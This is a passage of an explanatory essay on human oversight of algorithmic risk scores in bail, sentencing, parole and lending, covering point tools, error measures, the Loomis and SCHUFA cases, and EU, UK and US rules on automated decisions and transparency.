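# Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decisions in Sentencing, Parole and Lending, and Why Transparency Does Not Guarantee Fairness

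## How risk scores enter sentencing, parole and lending

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss a court date or default on a loan. Judges in many countries see these scores at sentencing. Parole boards, which decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison, use them to sort candidates for release, and lenders use them to approve, price or refuse credit. In the United States, judges also see scores at bail hearings, where they decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and on what conditions. Nearly two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a scoring tool at that stage, according to a 2019 survey cited in *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes such tools.

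In most of these institutions, a judge, parole board member or loan officer sees the score and can decide otherwise. This is one form of human oversight, a term for any arrangement in which people can check, change or stop an automated system's decisions. Whether a reviewer can catch a mistake depends a good deal on where it entered the process, and mistakes can enter at several points between an old court file and a new decision.

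### From records to points

Developers search large sets of past cases for facts that correlate with the outcome they want to predict. These facts need not cause the outcome. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on sentencing in Virginia, defines a risk factor as any item that correlates with the outcome and comes before it. The developers then give each factor a weight and convert the weights into points.

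The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that courts in several US states use, is simple enough to calculate by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) contains the full point tables. For example, police might arrest a 21-year-old man for a nonviolent offence while an earlier charge is still pending. He has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) and missed one hearing last year. On the scale for missing court, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed hearing. A conversion table turns these four points into a score of 4 out of 6. On the scale for a new arrest, he gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing. These seven points convert to a score of 5.

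Credit scores rest on the same idea, with repayment history and existing debts in place of convictions.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that most risk tools deployed in criminal justice use classical statistics. These methods are older and simpler than public debate about artificial intelligence often suggests. The weights in the Public Safety Assessment seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker discloses little about it, appears to be similarly simple. The review identified only one deployed system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Studies disagree on whether machine learning predicts crime better than the older methods, perhaps because the tools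 use so few inputs: age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. So when a human reviewer misses a bad score, the complexity of the formula will seldom be the reason.

### From points to a recommendation

Before a total of seven points can guide a decision, someone has to set a cutoff and call the people above it high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that no data can settle whether that cutoff belongs at a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending. The choice depends on how many people one is prepared to detain needlessly to prevent a crime.

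The cut-off for "low risk" sometimes has more to do with prison budgets than with danger. When Virginia abolished parole in 1994, its legislature wanted to offset the cost of longer terms for violent offenders by keeping a quarter of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders out of prison. *Assessing Risk* describes how the state's sentencing commission then built a points tool and set the cut-off to produce a 25% diversion rate if judges always followed its recommendations. An offender who scores below the cut-off is recommended for an alternative such as probation, treatment or a shorter stay in a local jail.

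The same state uses a second tool that has the opposite effect, making sentencing recommendations harsher. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), a sex offender who scores 28 points or more always gets a prison recommendation, and the top of the recommended range rises by 50%. The increase is 100% at 34 points and 300% at 44, so a single point, from 33 to 34, can double it. The bottom and midpoint of the range don't change.

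The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026) explains that a prisoner can receive up to 19 points on ten factors, including age at first commitment, prior incarcerations, gang membership and conduct in prison. The total determines the prisoner's risk level, which a grid then combines with the seriousness of the offence to give a final score from 1 (poorest prospects) to 7. Men and women have different cut-offs for each risk level. A man with seven points is "high risk" but a woman with seven is "moderate risk", so for an offence of moderate severity he gets a 3 and she gets a 5.

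For these final scores, Texas recommends ranges of approval rates, such as 25% to 40% for prisoners at level 3 and 35% to 50% for those at level 5. A board can compare its yearly totals with such a range, but a panel member deciding a single case learns only that similar prisoners should get parole somewhat less than half the time.

At bail, the people who design the risk score usually don't decide which recommendation follows from it. The Public Safety Assessment does not recommend release, detention or any condition. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, local officials, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, draw up a grid that matches scores to conditions. In the Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), the 21-year-old with scores of 4 and 5 is assigned to Release Level 2, which means court reminders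 and a check-in at least once a month. A second missed hearing on his record would move him to Level 3, with check-ins at least twice a month. Another jurisdiction could attach quite different conditions to the same scores.

### Errors, and how researchers count them

Montana also publishes outcomes for each score. Among defendants with the highest risk score for a new arrest, 46% were not arrested again. Any rule that treats everyone in this group as dangerous will be wrong about nearly half of them.

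There are two ways to be wrong. A false positive is a person whom the tool rates high risk and who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a person whom it rates low risk and who does reoffend. Virginia's figures for drug offenders make a convenient example. Within three years of release, according to *Assessing Risk*, courts had convicted 12% of the low-risk group of a new felony, against 44% of the higher-risk group. Suppose that each group has 100 members:

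| | Reconvicted | Not reconvicted |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 44 | 56 (false positives) |
| Low risk | 12 (false negatives) | 88 |

The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those who were not reconvicted. Here it was 56 of 144, or 39%. Of the 56 people who were reconvicted, the tool missed 12, or 21%. It sorted 132 of the 200 people correctly, or 66%. Calling everybody low risk would have been right 72% of the time, because most people were not reconvicted, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. Moving the cut-off does not remove the errors, because a lower one catches more of the people who are later reconvicted but wrongly labels more people high risk, and a higher one does the reverse.

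Error counts depend on the cut-off, so researchers tend to report a measure that does not use one, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC in the Virginia example is about 0.70.

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of sentencing tools. In the independent studies with more than 500 participants, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Small studies and those co-written by a tool's developers tended to report higher figures. For bail tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues that found a range of 0.64 to 0.73. The tools clearly predict better than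 chance, but they also leave many mistakes for other people to catch. If a tool with an AUC of 0.65 compares someone who goes on to reoffend with someone who does not, it ranks the wrong person as riskier about one time in three.

These studies mostly omit numbers that would probably be more useful to a judge than the AUC, which measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Fazel and colleagues explain that a "high risk" group could reoffend at a rate of 30% or 70% with the same AUC. To know the rate, one needs the tool's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted rates match the real ones. Two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for the same tool for sexual reoffending, and in one of them the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Most studies did not give false positive rates. The review found no eligible validation study of Virginia's tool for nonviolent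 offenders, so the 12% and 44% above are based on the state commission's own research.

Studies measure reoffending by counting arrests or convictions, but many crimes lead to neither. Whether a crime leads to either depends partly on how heavily the police patrol the area.

### Three settings compared

The arithmetic is much the same in a courtroom and in a bank. The decisions around it differ.

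| Setting | What the score predicts | Who decides | What else may count | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | New arrest or conviction | Judge | Deserved punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation | False positive: the defendant, in needless prison time. False negative: new victims |
| Parole | Failure after release | Parole board or panel | Gravity of the offence, conduct in prison, victims' and officials' views, support outside | False positive: the prisoner, who stays inside. False negative: new victims |
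| Lending | Default | Loan officer or the lender's software | Profit, loan price, collateral | False positive: the applicant, who goes without credit, and the lender, who loses a good customer. False negative: the lender, and a borrower with unpayable debt |

Bail is the narrowest of the criminal justice decisions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research names only two outcomes that a judge may lawfully consider when choosing between release and detention, court appearance and rearrest, and these are what the bail tools predict. A bail judge who overrides (departs from) a tool's recommendation is therefore mostly disagreeing with its forecast. A sentencing judge, however, may accept that a burglar is low risk and still think that the crime deserves prison. *Assessing Risk* traces the usual compromise between blame and risk to the legal scholar Norval Morris, for whom blame sets the upper limit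 of a punishment and considerations such as risk may operate below it. Overrides at sentencing are hard to grade as right or wrong because a judge can reasonably override a recommendation without disagreeing about risk.

A lender loses money both when a borrower defaults and when it rejects someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason of its own to reduce both errors. Courts and parole boards have a more lopsided view of their mistakes, because a crime by a released prisoner leaves a victim and a police report, while nobody finds out when a board keeps a harmless prisoner in prison.

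### Informing, presuming and deciding alone

Institutions give risk scores very different amounts of power. In the weakest arrangement, a person considers the score and then makes the decision. Texas parole works this way, at least formally. Under the board's rules, panels have complete discretion and the guidelines score creates no presumption about release. Virginia's risk tool for nonviolent offenders is also advisory. The state counts judges as following the guidelines whether they impose the recommended alternative or the ordinary prison term, so they can ignore the tool without penalty.

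A score can also decide the outcome unless someone intervenes. Montana's matrix comes close to this. The judge sets conditions consistent with the matrix but has discretion to deviate because of the circumstances of the defendant or the case. The judge still signs the order, but the matrix determines the default conditions.

Finally, a score may take effect with no human review. Kentucky comes close to this. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page describes a protocol under which court staff release low- to moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours and certain felonies without contacting a judge. The staff apply criteria from the state's Supreme Court together with a risk assessment, and people who do not qualify go before a judge. Because the protocol only allows release, any unreviewed mistake in the score is a false negative, and a person wrongly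 rated as dangerous still gets a hearing. When a lender's software refuses applicants outright, no person reviews the false positives.

### What a reviewer is supposed to do

Institutions adopted risk scores partly because formulas seemed to predict better than professionals. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research cites a 1996 analysis of 136 studies in support, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that direct comparisons with human predictions give mixed results. If the formula does predict better, a reviewer who only makes a second prediction adds little, so the case for having a reviewer depends on the other work they do.

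Part of human oversight is catching errors. Suppose the second missed hearing on a young man's record belongs to somebody else with the same name. The tool works as designed and adds up his score correctly, but the error in his record puts him on Release Level 3. Only a person who checks the file behind the score, or asks him, will notice the mistake.

A reviewer can also consider facts that the tool never had. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research warn that a defendant with no criminal history who faces a charge of first-degree violence will score very low on the Public Safety Assessment. Their guide tells judges to consider the charge itself, what the lawyers and victims say, and the defendant's work, family and housing. But irrelevant factors can also sway a reviewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of information available to a judge but not to a formula,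 and then list demeanour and the judge's own fatigue among the things that distort human predictions. The guide also advises jurisdictions to limit the kinds of case in which judges deviate, for fear that exceptions will become the norm.

Officials who draw up a grid make a value judgment about how much risk is tolerable. They make it with a typical defendant in mind, so the reviewer has to ask whether it suits the defendant in the case. In sentencing, that includes asking what the crime deserves, which the score does not measure.

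Texas parole panel members must give reasons for every vote to approve or deny parole, and prisoners who are denied receive a written explanation.

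## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Lawmakers wanted people involved in computer-assisted judgments about others well before most of today's risk tools existed. A French statute of 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on automated processing that described someone's profile or personality. In 1995 an EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts by giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or reliability. Neither law specified what the person responsible for the decision had to do.

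The United States had no general statute of this kind. Its courts took up the question under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, when a man in Wisconsin objected that a secret formula had helped send him to prison.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

The case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

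Before the hearing, the judge received a presentence report, a background file on the defendant, with a COMPAS assessment attached. Loomis scored high on all three of the assessment's measures, which were pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

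Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. First, he argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but could not check his COMPAS score because the tool's maker, Northpointe, kept the formula as a trade secret. Second, he argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS compares people with groups. Third, he objected that the tool took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

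The court rejected all three arguments without dissent. On secrecy, it noted that Loomis could compare the 21 questions and answers listed in his report with his own record. The answers included 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Earlier rulings had condemned sentences based on information that the judge had and the defendant did not, but Loomis and the judge had the same report. Loomis was also free to argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

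This reasoning deals well with mistakes in a defendant's record, which he can spot by reading the answers. But if the formula gives too much weight to an early first arrest, the score can be wrong even when every answer is true, and neither the defendant nor the judge can find out.

The court agreed with Loomis that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals, and it accepted that letting the score determine a sentence would raise due process problems. It relied on the judge to prevent this. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools miss, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. The court also reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. It found no proof that the judge had relied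 on Loomis's sex.

So judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score, within limits. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list the limits, along with five warnings:

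- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
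- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A conscientious judge could read all this and still not know how to use the score. If some studies suggest that the tool overstates the risk that minority offenders pose, the judge must still decide whether to treat an 8 as a 7, treat it as a 5, or ignore it.

The sentencing judge in Loomis's case had seen none of the five warnings, because the court had only just written them. The court upheld the sentence because the judge said at a later hearing that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. From this the court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". His statement is weak evidence, because nobody, including the judge, can observe the sentence he would have passed without seeing the score, and at the original hearing he had listed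 the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The limits on using a score are also hard to apply. A judge may consider it when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but may not let it determine whether he goes to prison, and for a defendant like Loomis these were much the same question.

Two justices wrote separately about how judges should exercise this discretion. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also complained that her colleagues had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works, had got few answers, and had then refused to let Northpointe file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Trial judges, who have less time and hear from fewer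 lawyers, were now expected to scrutinize the tool when the state's highest court had not managed to. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

In Europe the presence of a human decision-maker can determine whether a rule applies at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits wholly automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. TLT, a law firm, lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the result. People do not have to invoke the prohibition for it to apply, as another firm explains in Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

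This leaves a loophole, because a bank can say that a human decided even if its employee signs every refusal the computer proposes.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A bank had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it a poor score for her. When she asked for the data behind the score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

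The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship. Otherwise, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation of the score. Matheson, a law firm, points out that the agency knows the formula but does not make the lending decision, while the bank that does generally has no access to the formula.

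A credit agency's legal position therefore depends on how loan officers at other companies use its scores. If a bank's officers never approve applicants with poor scores, even when the rest of the file looks good, the score sent to that bank would be an automated decision. The same score might be only a piece of information at a bank whose officers routinely approve such applicants. The court did not specify how often officers have to depart from the score to make the difference.

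This test is tougher than Wisconsin's in one respect. The Wisconsin court took a judge's word about how much a score mattered in one case, whereas the CJEU looked at what usually happened to people with low scores. But frequent agreement with the score does not show whether officers review the files. They may refuse nearly everyone with a low score because they no longer read the files, or because they read them carefully and find the score is nearly always right.

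The judgment did not end credit scoring in Germany. According to the National Law Review, the court left the administrative court in Wiesbaden, where the case began, to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

When authorities process personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, the GDPR does not apply. Judges and parole boards instead fall under a separate 2016 EU directive, often called the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 also prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal or other significant effects, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

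Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The amendment would let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seemed to share some of these doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft of their position appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White's account of it in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not mention Article 22. Parliament had not yet agreed a position and had more than 1,000 amendments to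 consider, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The existing article stays in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 is mostly about whether a person made the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also describes what that person should be able to do. Its Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so people can oversee them effectively during use.

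In lending, the high-risk category includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or produce a credit score, except those that detect fraud. In criminal justice, it includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties among these authorities, so the category probably covers systems used in many parole decisions. Systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, are also high-risk. A simple points table may not be covered, because the Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and it is debatable whether a sum that a clerk can do by hand meets that definition.

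For systems that qualify, Article 14 lists what a reviewer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The lending examples are illustrations and do not come from the Act.

| Under Article 14, a reviewer must be able to | What this could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Knowing that the developers had little data on self-employed applicants, and noticing when refusals suddenly double |
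| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Reading the file before agreeing with a refusal |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 620 means a 5% or a 15% chance of default |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving an applicant whom the model would refuse |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Halting automatic refusals while the bank repairs a faulty data feed |

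The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the bank or public authority that uses it. These measures should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires the bank or authority to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, so one parole officer can review a risk score alone.

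The duties in Article 14 concern what reviewers are equipped to do, and the article doesn't specify how many of a system's errors they must catch. The duty about automation bias is especially modest, since reviewers can be aware that they tend to trust the computer and still trust it.

These duties do not yet bind providers of lending and justice systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that summer postponed the date to 2 December 2027. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A credit model that goes on sale in November 2027 and is never substantially modified could therefore stay outside Article 14 for as long as a bank uses it. Systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities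 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or on their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For example, police could not use such a system to pick out likely burglars by age, address and debts alone, but could use one to help a detective assess a man whose fingerprints were on the broken window of a burgled house.

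The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling exempts tools that support a human assessment, but only if that assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime, such as fingerprints. An officer's approval of a list of names based only on profiles would not qualify, because it adds no facts. The exemption is hard to apply to reoffending scores because it concerns involvement in a crime, while a parole board wants to know about future crimes. However, the Act's high-risk list includes predictions of reoffending that do not rest solely on profiling, so lawmakers evidently meant to permit some of them. A parole score that draws on proven offences and conduct in prison seems more likely to be high-risk than illegal.

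### What counts as human involvement

Some newer laws try to define when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful. Parallel rules cover bodies that enforce the criminal law. The Act also made automated decisions easier to use. Most are now lawful if the organisation informs people, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health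 or ethnicity.

California has the most concrete definition of human involvement. Under its privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, a human is involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the business is using automated decision-making technology and is subject to the rules on it. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those rules. The regulations do not apply to courts, and much bank lending also falls outside them because the state's privacy law exempts personal information already subject to the federal financial privacy statute.

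Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2024, covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including one about a loan, even if a person made the decision. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The Act did not define what the human reviewer had to do, and it treated many banks as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it.

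| Law | When a human's part changes the legal position | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision that is not solely automated is outside the prohibition | Not defined; after SCHUFA, a lender that draws strongly on a score can make the score itself the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions | Be meaningfully involved, with the extent of profiling taken into account |
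| California's regulations | Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions | Understand the output, review it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
| Colorado's Act, as passed in 2024 | Human review comes on appeal; a human decision at the start does not remove the system from the Act | Not defined |

Suppose that a loan officer reads each file for a few minutes, understands the score, and needs a manager's permission to approve anyone below the cut-off. Under California's test, the officer's review does not count because the officer cannot change the outcome. British law would probably give the same answer, but with more room for argument. Under the GDPR, the answer would depend largely on how often the manager agreed. Colorado's Act would have applied whatever the officer did. This is an advantage, because a company gains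 nothing by hiring people to press a button if their presence does not exempt it from any duties.

California's test also sets no standard for results. An officer can understand a score, read the whole file, have full authority to depart from the recommendation, and still make worse decisions than the formula would have produced alone.

### Ben Green's two objections

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, centres a critique on that possibility. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them into three approaches. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 does. Some stress that officials keep their discretion and that the algorithm only advises them, which is how Wisconsin's highest court dealt with COMPAS. Others require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that people must understand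 the system and be able to override it.

Green's first objection is that these policies rely on reviewers to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people cannot do. Green argues that research shows people defer to bad advice and that, when they do override a recommendation, it is often a good one. On this view, a rule against solely automated decisions is the weakest protection, because even a superficial human role may satisfy it. But a stricter standard does not help much if well-trained officials with time and authority also fail to tell good scores from bad.

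The other objection is that requiring human review does harm. If officials and the public believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool without fixing it. The requirement also makes responsibility easier to dodge, because the vendor can say that its product only informs a judge, and the agency can blame the judge for following it.

The Wisconsin case closely fits this description. The court acknowledged that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated the tool locally and that some studies suggested racial disparities. Any of these problems might have been a reason to keep the score out of sentencing until it was resolved, but the court instead turned each one into a warning for the judge.

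The second objection depends heavily on the first, however. If reviewers did catch most of the serious errors, confidence in them would not be false, and a somewhat faulty tool with a good reviewer could be better than either alone. What agencies would do without the requirement also matters. An agency that could not point to a human reviewer might drop its algorithm, or might use it without review. Green's survey covers what policies require, so evidence of how well reviewers perform has to come from studies of people using the scores. The survey was also limited to government, and a lender that loses money on its own bad loans may watch its reviewers more closely than a court does. Green would shift the burden to institutions, which would have to justify an algorithm and its oversight before adopting it.

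### A hearing, and someone to answer for the decision

A human decision-maker might be worth having even if accuracy did not improve. In *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin discussed at length, a man's death sentence rested partly on a report that his lawyers had not seen. The US Supreme Court's leading opinion found a violation of due process because he had had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information. Denying information challenges its accuracy, but an explanation can matter even when the information is accurate. A man may accept that he missed two hearings and still want the judge to know that he was looking after a dying parent.

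Part of the case for human judgment is about dignity. Locking someone up because people with similar records often reoffend treats him as a member of a category. A hearing at least lets him answer as an individual, in front of someone who has to listen and could be persuaded. He may care about this even if he loses. Another part of the case is about responsibility. A judge signs the order and gives reasons, an appeal court can reverse it, and in many American states voters can remove the judge. Nobody can hold a formula responsible in this way, and its designers never meet the defendant.

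These are good reasons to want human review, but they do not justify a reviewer who merely approves what the computer proposes. A prisoner gains little dignity from speaking to a parole board that would have followed the score whatever he said. If board members privately treat the score as decisive, they also mislead everyone about who is responsible when they sign the decision. Someone who defends human review on these grounds should want reviewers to have time, access to the whole file and real power to decide otherwise, which is close to what California requires of businesses.

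The argument is also stronger in some settings than in others. A criminal sentence expresses the community's condemnation, which would be strange to receive from a machine, but many people who apply for a small loan would rather have an instant answer than a conversation. Even in court, a hearing can leave defendants worse off. If judges who listen to defendants and then override the scores end up detaining more people who would have done no harm, those people spend time in jail because of the procedure, and it is doubtful that they would all think the hearing was worth it.

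## What disclosure, explanation and audit can show

A hearing is of little use to someone contesting a score if neither they nor the judge can find out how it was produced. The usual remedy is transparency, which means disclosing how a system works, what data it used or why it reached a given result. An institution can disclose one of these without disclosing the others.

### Four things called transparency

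| What the institution discloses | What it contains | Who can read it | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published formula | Factors, weights and cut-offs | Anyone, if the formula is simple | Wrong arithmetic; factors that should not count | False entries in a person's record; poor predictions in a new place |
| Reasons for the person affected | The few factors that counted most against them | That person and any lawyer | False entries that the person recognises | Badly chosen weights; the treatment of other people |
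| An explanation for the reviewer | The factors that raised or lowered this score | The judge, parole board member or loan officer | A factor that makes no sense in this case; a fact the score omits | Plausible false entries; an explanation that misdescribes the model |
| Records for an auditor | Inputs, scores, overrides and outcomes in many cases | A regulator, a court's expert or a hired firm | Patterns across cases, such as one group's higher refusal rate | Facts nobody recorded; what refused applicants would have done with a loan |

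The Public Safety Assessment's published point tables let a defendant check his total, but they will not help him notice that his record includes someone else's missed hearing. A short list of reasons that included "missed hearings" would probably help him notice the error.

Other faults are visible only to an auditor. In 2019, customers complained that Apple's credit card gave husbands far higher limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator reviewed the records of nearly 400,000 applications to Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories. A wife with a low limit could not have told from her own file whether the bank had discriminated unlawfully.

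Disclosure is the first of five steps that might lead to a fairer decision. Someone then has to understand the information and find the fault in it, the fault has to violate a standard, and someone with the power to correct it has to do so. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of faults would be corrected (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is illustrative, and some steps seem to succeed considerably less often.

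### The case against secret formulas

The strongest argument for disclosure comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In 2020 she, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued that the long dispute over whether COMPAS is racially unfair had distracted people from the more basic problem that nobody outside the company can check a score. The full questionnaire has up to 137 items, and someone could type the wrong answer to any of them. In records from Florida, Rudin and her colleagues found people with long criminal histories and low scores, but they could not tell whether the low scores came from typing errors or from the formula working as intended.

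The company behind COMPAS replied that its risk scales use only a small part of the questionnaire. That leaves less room for error, but one wrong answer can still matter. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 after COMPAS rated him high risk. According to the law professor Rebecca Wexler, he could see that prison staff had answered a question about his conduct incorrectly. Because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the answer mattered or persuade anyone to correct it. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had treated the chance to check the answers against one's own record as a real protection, but Rodríguez found the mistake that way and still had to argue for his release despite the score.

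Rudin and another group of colleagues tested whether secret formulas predict much better than open ones, which might justify the secrecy. They had a computer search for very short sets of rules, and it found one that predicted arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS did on the Florida data. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everybody else.

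A defendant could check that in under a minute. Rudin's work therefore shows that secrecy hides errors in the inputs and prevents people from challenging them, and that it does not make predictions more accurate, at least when predicting arrests from records like these. This is a good reason to refuse secret tools in court, but it does not show that an open tool is fair. The short rules predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man who comes before the court, including those with no prior offences. People who read and fully understand this rule may still disagree about whether a judge should see its prediction.

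### What a refused applicant learns

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must send an adverse action notice, which either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. One purpose of the notice is to bring transparency to lending decisions, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

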